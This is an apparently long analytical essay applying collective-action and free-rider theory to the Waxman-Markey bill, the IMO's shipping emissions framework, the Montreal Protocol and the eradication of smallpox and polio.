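Olson's theory does not explain why the losers lobbied more effectively, since many of the expected winners were also large companies. The Senate's rules probably helped the bill's opponents, who needed only 41 votes to block it. Some of the businesses that stood to gain most may also have been small or not yet founded.

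The bill tried to buy off its opponents by giving away most of the permits at first. According to emLab, Meng and Rode found that directing free permits to the right companies could have raised the bill's chance of passing. A free permit wins little extra support from a company that already expects to gain from the bill, but it could reduce resistance from a more effective opponent.

Waxman-Markey is only a partial test of the free-rider explanation, because it would have bound every large American polluter but not China or India. In 2010, the US government estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide did $21 of damage worldwide, and that between 7% and 23% of this fell on the United States. Cutting a tonne was therefore worth less than $5 to Americans, well below the price at which the Congressional Budget Office expected permits to trade. A senator who cared only about American interests could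 have voted against the bill even without any lobbying. The bill's sponsors anticipated this worry, and included a rule that from 2020 importers of goods such as steel would have to buy permits if the goods came from countries without comparable limits.

### A charge on the world's ships

Shipping is a better test because one rule can cover most of the world's fleet. Ships produce about 3% of global greenhouse gas emissions, but national pledges under the Paris Agreement do not cover international voyages. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can make binding rules. In 2023 its members, including the United States, agreed to aim for net-zero emissions by around 2050.

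The Net-Zero Framework was the plan for getting there. It set two targets for the emissions from each unit of energy in a ship's fuel (Gabbatiss, 2025, *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero*). A shipowner would pay $100 for each tonne between the two targets, and would either pay $380 or buy a credit from a cleaner ship for each tonne above the easier one. A ship that emitted 100 tonnes on ordinary fuel in 2028 would owe $100 a tonne on 13 tonnes and $380 a tonne on 4, or $2,820 in all.

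| | 2028 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Easier target, cut in emissions per unit of energy | 4% | 30% |
| Harder target | 17% | 43% |
| Average charge per tonne if the ship makes no cuts | $28 | $127 |

The last figure assumes that the two prices stay the same, but Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy notes that the framework fixed them only until 2030. Researchers at University College London expected the charge to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first, for a fund that would reward cleaner fuels and help poorer countries. They also expected it to cut shipping emissions to only 10% below their 2008 level by 2030, whereas the IMO's goal was at least 20% below.

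Most shoppers would hardly have noticed the charge. Moving a container from China to Europe emits very roughly one tonne of greenhouse gases. If the container holds 5,000 pairs of shoes and the shipping line passes on the whole charge, each pair would cost about half a cent more in 2028 and two and a half cents more in 2035. The effect would be larger for cheap, heavy goods such as grain, and for remote countries that import much of their food. The IMO therefore promised to study food prices further, according to its record of the meeting, *Marine Environment Protection Committee (MEPC 83), 7 to 11 April 2025* (2025).

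Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper, reported UN estimates that earlier versions of the plan would lower world output by 0.03% to 0.07% by 2030, not counting climate benefits. A shipping consultant quoted in Schonhardt's *Trump officials go all out to block carbon tax on shipping* (2025) also expected little near-term effect on freight costs. Opponents claimed the framework could cost the industry $300 billion by 2035. Lloyd's List's *$300bn a year in NZF costs?* calls this a worst case that assumes no ship changes its fuel.

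Most of the shipping industry wanted the charge, although shipowners would have paid it. The International Chamber of Shipping, whose members own more than 80% of the world's merchant fleet, had even supported a levy on every tonne. If only one shipowner buys cleaner fuel, that owner loses customers to cheaper rivals, but if all face the same charge, each can pass it on to customers. The industry also feared that without a global rule it would face a different charge in every region. Shipowners were like the taxpayer in the thousand-member example, who will not pay voluntarily but will vote for a tax that binds everyone.

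The losers were mainly those who sell fuel to ships. Ships burned 211 million tonnes of it in 2023, about 5% of the world's oil. Gas exporters hoped that ships would switch to liquefied natural gas, but the framework would eventually have charged ships running on it too. Some tanker companies also objected, including Frontline and Saudi Arabia's Bahri, according to Insurance Journal's *Shippers Warn Net Zero Plan Could Cost Over $300 Billion by 2035* (2025).

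### How the supporters lost their majority

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia forced a vote on the framework and lost 63 to 16. China, India, Brazil and the European Union's members voted for it. Pacific island states abstained because they wanted a stronger measure, and about 25 countries abstained in all. The United States had walked out of the talks earlier that week.

The framework still needed formal adoption in October by two-thirds of the countries voting, a share the April vote had easily exceeded. It would then take effect automatically for every country that did not opt out. Opting out would gain a country little, because its ships would still have to comply in other countries' ports.

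A week before the October meeting, the US government tried to change the result by threatening sanctions, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported the framework. According to *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, by Friedman, Bearak and Smialek in the *New York Times*, which draws on accounts from nine diplomats, American officials then told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors could no longer go ashore in US ports if he voted in favour, and told Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* reports that European officials gave POLITICO similar accounts. The US government denied intimidating anyone, but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal and had worked with Saudi Arabia to do so.

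On 17 October, 57 countries voted to put off the decision for a year and 49 voted against the delay. Lloyd's List reported that another 21 abstained, including Greece and Cyprus, both of which have large fleets. China voted for the delay, although it had supported the framework in April. According to Offshore Energy (2025), Singapore proposed the motion, having drafted the compromise on which the framework was based. Some supporters of the framework apparently preferred a delay to a defeat. The Maritime Executive reported that they had realised they might not win by a convincing margin, and noted that countries with more than half of the world's registered tonnage can overturn a vote by objecting afterwards. Three small countries, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, have more than 40% of the world's tonnage.

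Threats like these work by giving supporters a reason to free-ride on each other's votes. Suppose the framework is worth $20 million to an island state, and voting for it would bring American penalties of $5million. The state would accept the penalties if its vote were sure to secure the framework. But with more than a hundred countries voting, the chance that its vote decides the outcome might be 2%. Voting yes is then worth $400,000 on average and costs $5 million, so the state does better to leave the vote to others. If all the supporters do the same, they lose a measure that each would have paid for. This use of penalties is the reverse of what Olson thought large groups needed, which was to penalize members who failed to contribute.

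### The retreat of 2026

The talks resumed in the spring of 2026. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the framework was still largely intact in September, but by the end of November a working group had failed to agree on a text. *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (Ship & Bunker, 2026) reports that several delegations were now arguing that compulsory payments fell outside the part of the treaty that the framework was meant to amend.

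The IMO did not hold the postponed vote on 4 December 2026, the date it had reserved. Governments instead approved the outline of a weaker package, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The package would start with a single target, at a level still to be negotiated, and split it into two at some later date. Shipowners who miss the target could invest in cleaner shipping instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return. One delegate said nobody really knew how this would work. Negotiations on the new text will continue in April 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030 at the earliest.

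Most governments taking part, including those of the EU, China and Brazil, still backed the original framework. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports his view that forcing a decision without unity could make the rules harder to carry out. He has a point, since governments must inspect ships and certify fuels for the rules to work. But seeking everyone's agreement gives a few opponents something close to a veto, which the IMO's voting rules do not. Supporters had already made a large concession for unity. Before the April 2025 meeting, more than 60 countries backed a levy on all shipping emissions, and one analysis found that they probably had enough votes to pass it. They gave up the levy for the framework, which the opponents still opposed.

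Without a global charge, shipping is changing slowly. According to the IMO, the fleet's emissions per unit of transport capacity were 31.0% below the 2008 level in 2023 and 33.1% below it in 2025. Biofuels made up 1.2% of the fuel ships reported using in 2025. Owners are ordering ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades, as the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) points out.

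### Free riding or a fight over who loses

These cases bear on the argument that climate politics is a conflict over who wins and loses, not a free-rider problem. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) reviewed policy data, archives and interviews, and found that governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did or whether a treaty existed to limit free riding.

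Kennard and Schnakenberg replied that this evidence does not rule out free riding. With or without a treaty, a selfish country still makes the emissions cuts that pay for themselves at home, as the United States would according to Bilal and Känzig's figures. It free rides by skipping the more expensive cuts that would benefit the world, so showing that a country free rides requires evidence about which cuts it rejected and why.

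Aklin and Mildenberger were not persuaded, and replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). They have a point, since a theory that fits both action and inaction is hard to test. But their own explanation is hard to test too. A country with a weak climate policy may have a powerful coal industry, or it may be leaving the work to others, and often both are true.

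Waxman-Markey does not settle the question. The lobbying records show a conflict between companies that stood to gain and those that stood to lose, but on Meng and Rode's estimate the bill would probably have had only slightly better than even odds without the lobbying. The bill's rules on imports show that Congress also worried about countries that did nothing to cut emissions. Even that worry was partly about winners and losers at home, since steelworkers fear losing their jobs to foreign plants more than they fear other countries benefiting from US cuts without making their own.

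The shipping vote is much harder to explain by free riding. A free rider benefits when others pay, so it has no reason to punish them for paying, yet the United States threatened to do so. If it had feared that other countries' ships would escape the charge, it could have asked for stricter enforcement, but in 2026 it proposed a voluntary scheme of rewards to the IMO. Its behaviour fits a government that expected to lose from the charge even if everyone else paid it.

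That does not make the United States a small interest group of the kind Olson described. Its officials gave several reasons, including higher prices for American consumers and a general hostility to climate agreements, and it is hard to say how much the interests of oil and gas companies mattered. The US position also depended on who was in office, since the previous administration had agreed to the net-zero goal in 2023. Free riding still helps explain why shipowners won't buy cleaner fuel without a common rule, and why small states were so easily scared out of voting for one.

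## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits the production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has joined, and together they have phased out 99.5% of those chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty. Like a stable climate, the ozone layer is a summation good, and a country that cuts its own emissions shares the benefit with nearly 200 others. In Barrett's model of climate treaties, a treaty on a problem like this usually attracts only a few members.

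### From hypothesis to phase-out

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they reach the upper atmosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases their chlorine. Chlorine is not used up when it reacts with ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

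At the time, the United States used almost half of the world's CFCs. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the government banned most of them. Canada, Sweden and Norway did the same. World emissions fell for a few years, then rose again as other uses grew.

In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research but not to cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Two months later, Joseph Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. Nobody had predicted such a large loss. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol in Montreal, which required industrialised members to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Scientists still disputed the cause of the ozone hole, and research aircraft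 were over Antarctica that month collecting the measurements that would link it to chlorine.

Members agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the treaty's success largely to American self-interest. He cites estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency published in 1988, in billions of 1985 dollars:

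| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States meets the treaty's limits alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All members meet them | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

Even if no other country had acted, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent. By Olson's test, this makes it close to a privileged group of one. It could not have saved the ozone layer alone, because emissions elsewhere would have kept growing, but it had good reason to make its own cuts. It also had good reason to press for a treaty, because it stood to gain another $2.2 trillion, the difference between the two rows, if everyone else joined in, at no further cost.

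Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future. The agency counted effects as late as 2165 and used a low discount rate, so a calculation that gave less weight to the distant future would produce a much smaller benefit. But even if the agency had overestimated the benefit fiftyfold, the benefit of acting alone would still have exceeded the cost.

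The $21 billion covered only the modest cuts agreed in 1987. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the tightened treaty would cost C$235 billion worldwide up to 2060. It estimated the benefits to fishing, farming and materials at C$459 billion, without putting a price on the 333,500 skin cancer deaths it expected the treaty to prevent. The complete phase-out was therefore a good bargain, though not as good as the 1987 cuts.

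Sunstein cites estimates that the Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion, even if every party had complied. He argues that the United States followed its own interest both times, and that the ozone problem was never a prisoner's dilemma for the countries that mattered most.

National costs and benefits can't be the whole explanation. People in Britain also get skin cancer, yet Britain was much more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting chemicals, and later much keener to limit greenhouse gases, according to the summary of Sunstein's comparison in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Orszag and Dinan, 2008). In another comment on Sunstein's article, Daniel Magraw questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable enough to support the argument. The United States also didn't behave entirely like a country that would act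 alone, since its own regulations for meeting the 1987 limits were to take effect only when the treaty did.

### Bringing in everyone else

The treaty's designers had to deal with countries that gained less from cutting CFCs and could leave the work to others. They also worried that CFC factories would move to countries outside the treaty and export from there. Members would then pay to switch while emissions continued elsewhere.

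Trade restrictions addressed both problems. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. They later stopped exporting CFCs to non-members and importing products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could not buy CFCs from the main producers or sell refrigerators containing CFCs in the main markets.

Barrett's model of a treaty among 100 countries shows why this could work. In his example, each country loses 2.5 by cutting its own emissions. Suppose that members also restrict trade with non-members, and that a country loses 0.05 for each trading partner it gives up. If 90 of the other 99 countries have joined, a country loses 4.50 in trade by staying out, but only 0.45 by joining, because it gives up trade with just the nine outsiders. Joining saves it 4.05 in trade, which is more than the 2.5 it loses by cutting emissions,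 so it joins. If only 50 have joined, it loses 2.50 in trade by staying out and 2.45 by joining. Joining then saves only 0.05, so it stays out. Joining becomes the better choice once at least 75 of the others have joined.

Trade restrictions can therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The treaty was to take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a government could ratify early without risking cuts while its main competitors made none. The treaty reached this minimum in time to take effect on 1 January 1989. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars and had begun making its own CFCs, joined in 1992.

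The threat was credible because blocking imports from outsiders also protected members' own companies, as the EU's carbon border charge does. It was practical because customs officers could identify a refrigerator filled with CFCs. Members considered banning imports of goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent, but decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A trade restriction based on carbon emissions faces the same difficulty with almost every product, because almost every product takes energy to make.

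Trade restrictions alone might not have persuaded the largest developing countries to join. The 1987 treaty gave countries that used little CFC ten extra years to comply, but China and India, which both expected to make many more refrigerators, refused to join. In 1990, industrialised countries agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. They offered $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

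The fund cost the United States very little. Its entire first budget of $240 million was about a hundredth of one percent of the $2.2 trillion that the Environmental Protection Agency expected Americans to gain from other countries' cuts. The fund also made the trade restrictions easier to defend as fair, since poor countries no longer had to choose between losing trade and paying for a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

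Donors have recently become less generous. AllAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel estimated the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. Members agreed on $695 million in Kigali in November 2026, including $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is about half the panel's estimate and less than the $965 million agreed for the previous three years.

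The last important part of the design was a schedule that members could change. They can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and industrialised countries. The change then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without new ratifications. In 1987, governments could therefore accept a modest cut without agreeing on how serious the problem was, and tighten it later as evidence came in. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) credits continuous monitoring of the ozone layer with supporting these successive changes.

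Adding a chemical to the treaty takes an amendment, which each country must ratify. In 2016, members used one to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs. HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The 2022 scientific assessment estimated that the 2016 amendment will avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. CFCs are strong greenhouse gases too, and IISD, a Canadian research institute, cites an estimate that the treaty's original limits will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050.

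Members have been patient with countries that tried to comply and failed. In 1995, Russia announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The other members supported financial help on the condition that Russia restrict its CFC exports, and Russia used foreign money to close its last CFC factories in 2000.

### Why the producers gave way

A few chemical companies made nearly all of the world's CFCs, and one of them, the American company DuPont, made about a quarter. By Olson's reasoning, such a concentrated industry should have been able to defeat a measure whose benefits were spread across billions of people, and it mostly did so for about ten years.

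In 1975, DuPont promised in newspaper advertisements that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were a health hazard. But in 1980 it helped set up a lobby group of producers and users, which opposed further regulation until September 1986, when it supported an international limit on the growth of CFC production.

In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators who had reminded him of the 1975 promise that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of more than a hundred scientists organised by NASA reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

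Researchers disagree about why DuPont changed sides. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that it saw a chance to make money. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could produce, and they brought in only about 2% of the company's revenue. Substitutes would be more expensive, harder to make and protected by patents.

Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from CFCs and could earn $25 million from a substitute that costs customers three times as much. If it switched alone, it would earn nothing because its customers would buy CFCs from a competitor, but it would earn the $25 million if a treaty banned CFCs for everyone. Such a company will oppose a rule that applies only to itself and support one that also applies to all its rivals, as most shipowners did with the charge on emissions. American producers also wanted a treaty because an environmental group had sued to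 force the government to regulate CFCs. Without a treaty, these producers might have faced strict rules at home while European producers faced none.

The timing, however, suggests that regulation came before profit. DuPont gave up most of its research on substitutes around 1980 because, without new rules, few customers would pay several times as much for them. It resumed the work in 1986, when rules looked likely again. In a 2003 history of the negotiations, Edward Parson found that the rapid progress on alternatives followed the treaty. The prospect of profit helps explain why DuPont, the largest producer, eventually stopped opposing regulation, but that profit depended on governments closing the market for CFCs.

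Many customers turned out not to need the expensive substitutes. Electronics companies had said they could not clean circuit boards without CFCs, then found that they could use water, or solder that left nothing to clean off. Sunstein adds that consumers had helped to weaken the industry's opposition by giving up CFC spray cans in the 1970s, which shrank the business it was defending.

The companies that stood to lose their CFC business were also best placed to sell the replacements, so governments did not have to compensate them. By contrast, a coal company facing the Waxman-Markey bill could not expect to become a leading maker of solar panels.

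### Would the cuts have happened anyway?

If cutting CFCs paid for itself, the treaty may only have recorded what countries already intended to do. Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea on the cuts countries made in the late 1980s, before the treaty's limits applied to them. If each country acts only in its own interest, taking the others' cuts as given, richer countries should cut more because they can afford more protection. Murdoch and Sandler found that they did, and that national income and two measures of how much a country was likely to value the ozone layer explained most of the differences between countries. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting alone and that the treaty may have been largely symbolic.

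Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that the data were poor. Many countries had not reported their emissions, so the organisation that compiled the figures estimated them, using a method that apparently created a link between income and cuts. The estimates also showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the UN. Murdoch and Sandler replied that policymakers had these figures at the time, so a model of their decisions should use them. That is a fair reason to use the figures for what a government believed other countries were doing, but a weaker reason to use them to measure what the government itself did.

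Barrett gave the treaty much more credit. In his view, some rich countries would have made some cuts on their own, but the trade restrictions and payments made it worthwhile for the rest to join and for every country to cut more. Sunstein acknowledges that he puts less emphasis than Barrett on enforcement and on the danger that production will move abroad.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) studied which countries ratified and when, and rejected free riding as an explanation for their decisions. This result fits either account, because a country has little reason to free ride if it gains by acting alone or if it would lose trade by staying out.

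The two sides mostly describe different periods. Murdoch and Sandler's evidence ends before the total phase-out, the Multilateral Fund and the entry of China and India. The early American cuts look like the first few units of a collective good that, in Olson's theory, a large member provides by itself. Almost 200 countries, many of them poor, seem much less likely to have given up CFCs completely without pressure or payment, especially since world use was rising again by the mid-1980s.

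### The return of CFC-11

A treaty with universal membership can still fail if members cheat or cannot control companies on their own territory. By 2010, reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had fallen to almost nothing. Sunlight destroys about 2% of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, and old foam and refrigerators leak a little more, so scientists could predict how quickly the concentration should fall. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues at NOAA, the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, reported that the concentration had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that the extra gas probably came from eastern Asia.

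Two investigations then traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted foam manufacturers there, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from a station each in South Korea and Japan, along with wind records, to work out where the polluted air had come from. They attributed 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

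The Chinese government inspected foam factories, closed illegal production sites and improved its testing. By 2019, worldwide emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes a year, back to roughly their level before the increase. More than half of that drop was in eastern China. No other member had to impose trade restrictions. Once the emissions were public, China had reason to stop them, because the companies were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty.

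The treaty relies on countries to report their own production, but a research network noticed the discrepancy. The detection depended partly on luck, because the two stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Scientists could not trace the rest of the increase as confidently, because large parts of the world have no such stations nearby.

Members still have not filled these gaps. At the November 2026 meeting they discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on terms for the countries that would host them. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, had warned in September that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery was disappearing. HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant,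 and the atmosphere contains more of it than countries' reports can account for. Members responded by encouraging each other to share data voluntarily and asking for more research.

Monitoring is itself a public good. A new station benefits every member, but the host country has to run it, and the station may reveal emissions from the host's own industry.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

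The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the Antarctic stratosphere has dropped from its peak around 2000 by about a third relative to its level before the hole appeared. In their most recent full assessment, from 2022, WMO and the UN Environment Programme projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

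The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and says recovery is still on track. If the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000, the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger than its peak of 10.5 million.

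A legal use of the chemicals may now matter more than illegal production. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, such as plastics and newer refrigerants, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts the typical figure at 3.6% and estimates that these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Members could tighten the exemption, but the companies that rely on it would then have to pay to stop the leaks without gaining a new product to sell.

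## Smallpox eradication and pandemic preparedness

Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, meaning that success depends on the country that makes the least effort, because a virus that survives in one country can spread back to all the others. Protecting the ozone layer is different, since a country that gives up CFCs helps a little whatever other countries do. Smallpox is the only human disease that governments have eradicated. The main campaign took less than eleven years and cost about $300 million, far less than the world has saved since, yet it was often within months of running out of money.

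### How one country can undo the work of the rest

An infection dies out when each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose one case would infect *R* people on average if nobody were immune. If a share *p* of the population is immune, that case infects *R*(1 − *p*) people on average, which is below one when *p* exceeds 1 − 1/*R*. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives polio an *R* of about 6, so a country has to immunise about 83% of its people to stop it. Measles spreads more than twice as easily, so about 92% must be immune. Smallpox had an unusually low *R*, which made it easier to stop.

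After a country eliminates a disease, people can bring it back from neighbouring countries. *Lessons and Benefits* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), part of the official history of the World Health Organization's eradication campaign, describes how refugees brought smallpox back to Bangladesh in 1972, two years after vaccinators had stopped it there. Rich countries had been free of smallpox since the 1950s, but they kept vaccinating their people and checking travellers' certificates in case it returned. They could stop paying for these precautions only by helping the countries that still had the disease.

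In Barrett's model, the last country with the disease eliminates it only if that country gains by doing so. Suppose elimination would cost the country 10. If it would save the country 12 on vaccinations and hospitals, the country needs only the assurance that the others will do their part, as in a stag hunt. If it would save only 8, the country will stop short, even if the rest of the world would save 500. Success elsewhere makes stopping short more likely, because fewer infections arrive from abroad and the country gains less from further effort. The WHO cannot compel the country to continue, but the other countries can pay it the missing 2 and still be far better off.

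Most countries with smallpox had enough reason to eliminate it. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, puts India's gain at about $150 million a year, against extra costs of about $17 million. India and many other poor countries had already tried and failed because they lacked the technical and managerial skills. Ethiopia had a weaker motive. According to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, famine was a much bigger problem there than smallpox, which circulated in a mild form.

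### What the world paid and what it saved

Fenner and colleagues estimated both sides of the account, in millions of dollars:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| International contributions, 1967–79 | 98 |
| Spending by the countries that had smallpox, 1967–79 | about 200 |
| Cost of smallpox to poor countries in 1967 alone | at least 1,000 |
| Cost of smallpox to rich countries in 1967 alone | 350 |

Barrett calculated that saving $1.35 billion every year is worth about $45 billion at a 3% discount rate, or 450 times the international contributions. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) gives a benefit-cost ratio of more than 400 to 1. Barrett leaves out the $200 million that poor countries spent, because he counts only the international money as a cost beyond that of controlling the disease. Including the $200 million lowers the ratio to about 150 to 1, and one of his earlier calculations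 gave 90 to 1.

However, these figures are based on a value of only about $825 per death, an estimate of lost production based on Indian incomes in the 1960s. Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, so a higher value for each life would raise the ratio greatly. Even ignoring deaths, the world saved about $420 million a year, more than the entire campaign cost over 13 years.

The United States had no smallpox, but protecting itself cost about $150 million in 1968. Most of this was for vaccinations, and another $42 million was for work missed because of the vaccine and its side effects. Nine Americans died of complications from the vaccine that year. If the United States had paid all the international costs of eradication itself, it would have gained about 50 times what it spent.

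By Olson's test, a country had reason to pay the whole international cost of eradication if it received more than about 0.2% of the benefit. The United States received about 11%, and other rich countries also passed the test. Fenner and colleagues assume that smallpox cost these countries 25 cents per inhabitant each year, so Britain, with about 55 million people, would have saved roughly $14 million a year. Discounted at 3% a year, those savings are worth more than four times the whole international cost.

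### A bargain that donors were slow to take

Countries are in a volunteer's dilemma when each of them would gain even by paying the whole cost alone. In Diekmann's model, the chance that nobody acts is at most the cost divided by the benefit. That ratio was about 2% for the United States, so the model predicts that some country would almost certainly have paid for eradication.

The WHO's members were slow to fund smallpox eradication. They adopted the goal in 1959, after a Soviet proposal, but provided almost no money for it. In 1966 they approved $2.4 million a year for a stronger campaign, by a margin of only two votes according to Barrett. Doubts about whether it could work were reasonable. The WHO was already trying to eradicate malaria, and *Control and Eradication*, by Miller, Barrett and Henderson, reports that this effort cost more than $2 billion and failed.

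The doubts became less reasonable as country after country got rid of smallpox, but money remained short. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, reports that in July 1975 the organisers had only $345,000 of the $1.56 million they needed for the following year on top of the WHO's regular budget. In February 1976, Ethiopia was the only country with known cases. Donald Henderson, the American doctor who led the campaign, wrote that money for the work there would run out in April or May. "One would have expected all sorts of support at this time," he added. The WHO had cut its own smallpox allocations by 29% while asking governments for special donations.

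These were the main voluntary contributions from 1967 to 1979:

| Donor | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| United States | 25.0 |
| Sweden | 15.7 |
| Soviet Union | 8.8 |
| Netherlands | 2.8 |
| Canada | 2.5 |
| Japan Shipbuilding Industry Foundation | 1.8 |
| Denmark | 1.1 |
| United Kingdom | 1.0 |
| Norway | 1.0 |

Another $34 million came from the WHO's regular budget, to which every member must contribute. The accounts understate the value of some gifts. The Soviet Union donated more than 1.4 billion doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979. Making a thousand doses in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40 in the early 1970s. At that price, the Soviet vaccine was worth $42 million to $56 million, about twice what the United States gave.

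Olson expected a group's large members to pay for its small ones. The United States gave the most money, but this came to about 12 cents per inhabitant, while Sweden gave almost $2. France and Italy are not on the list of donors, although both could stop vaccinating against smallpox when the campaign succeeded.

Barrett offers two explanations for the shortage. The United States may have held back because it hoped others would contribute, and because it thought that countries sharing the benefit should share the cost. Eradication also had no lobby. Nobody opposed it, but the savings were spread over whole populations, so no group stood to gain enough to campaign for it.

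The WHO's small smallpox staff partly made up for the lack of a lobby. It had about 50 people in 1967 and eventually more than 100. Fenner and colleagues found that every voluntary contribution followed personal appeals, often repeated, from its members.

### Finding the last cases

The campaign's first successes were in western and central Africa, where 17 of 21 countries eliminated smallpox within two years. Staff there learned that the disease spread more slowly than most people had thought, so they could stop it by quickly finding and containing each outbreak. A new forked needle also made vaccination simpler.

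In September 1973, smallpox was still endemic in Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Tens of thousands of health workers in Asia searched for cases, and in India the campaign paid small sums to beggar families with smallpox so that they would stay isolated. Sweden gave more than $9 million for the work in India and, with Norway and Denmark, more than $5 million for Bangladesh. Health workers stopped the disease in Asia in 1975.

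Ethiopia had few roads, so the United States paid nearly $2 million for helicopters. Eradication teams contained the last Ethiopian outbreak in August 1976, but by then war and refugees had carried the virus to Somalia, where the last natural outbreak occurred in October 1977.

Governments would stop vaccinating only if they were sure the virus was gone. Some governments had hidden cases in the past, so their own reports were not enough. Independent commissions visited 63 countries, usually at least two years after the last known case, and checked whether local health services would have noticed smallpox if it were still present. In May 1980, the WHO's members accepted the commissions' conclusion that smallpox had been eradicated.

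### Why polio has taken so much longer

In 1988, governments set out to eradicate polio within 12 years, but wild poliovirus has never stopped circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The eradication programme has cost more than $20 billion, and its current plan, which runs to 2029, has a budget of $6.9 billion. In October 2025 it announced a 40% cut to its 2026 budget because donors were reducing their aid. New pledges of $1.9 billion that December filled most of the longer-term funding gap.

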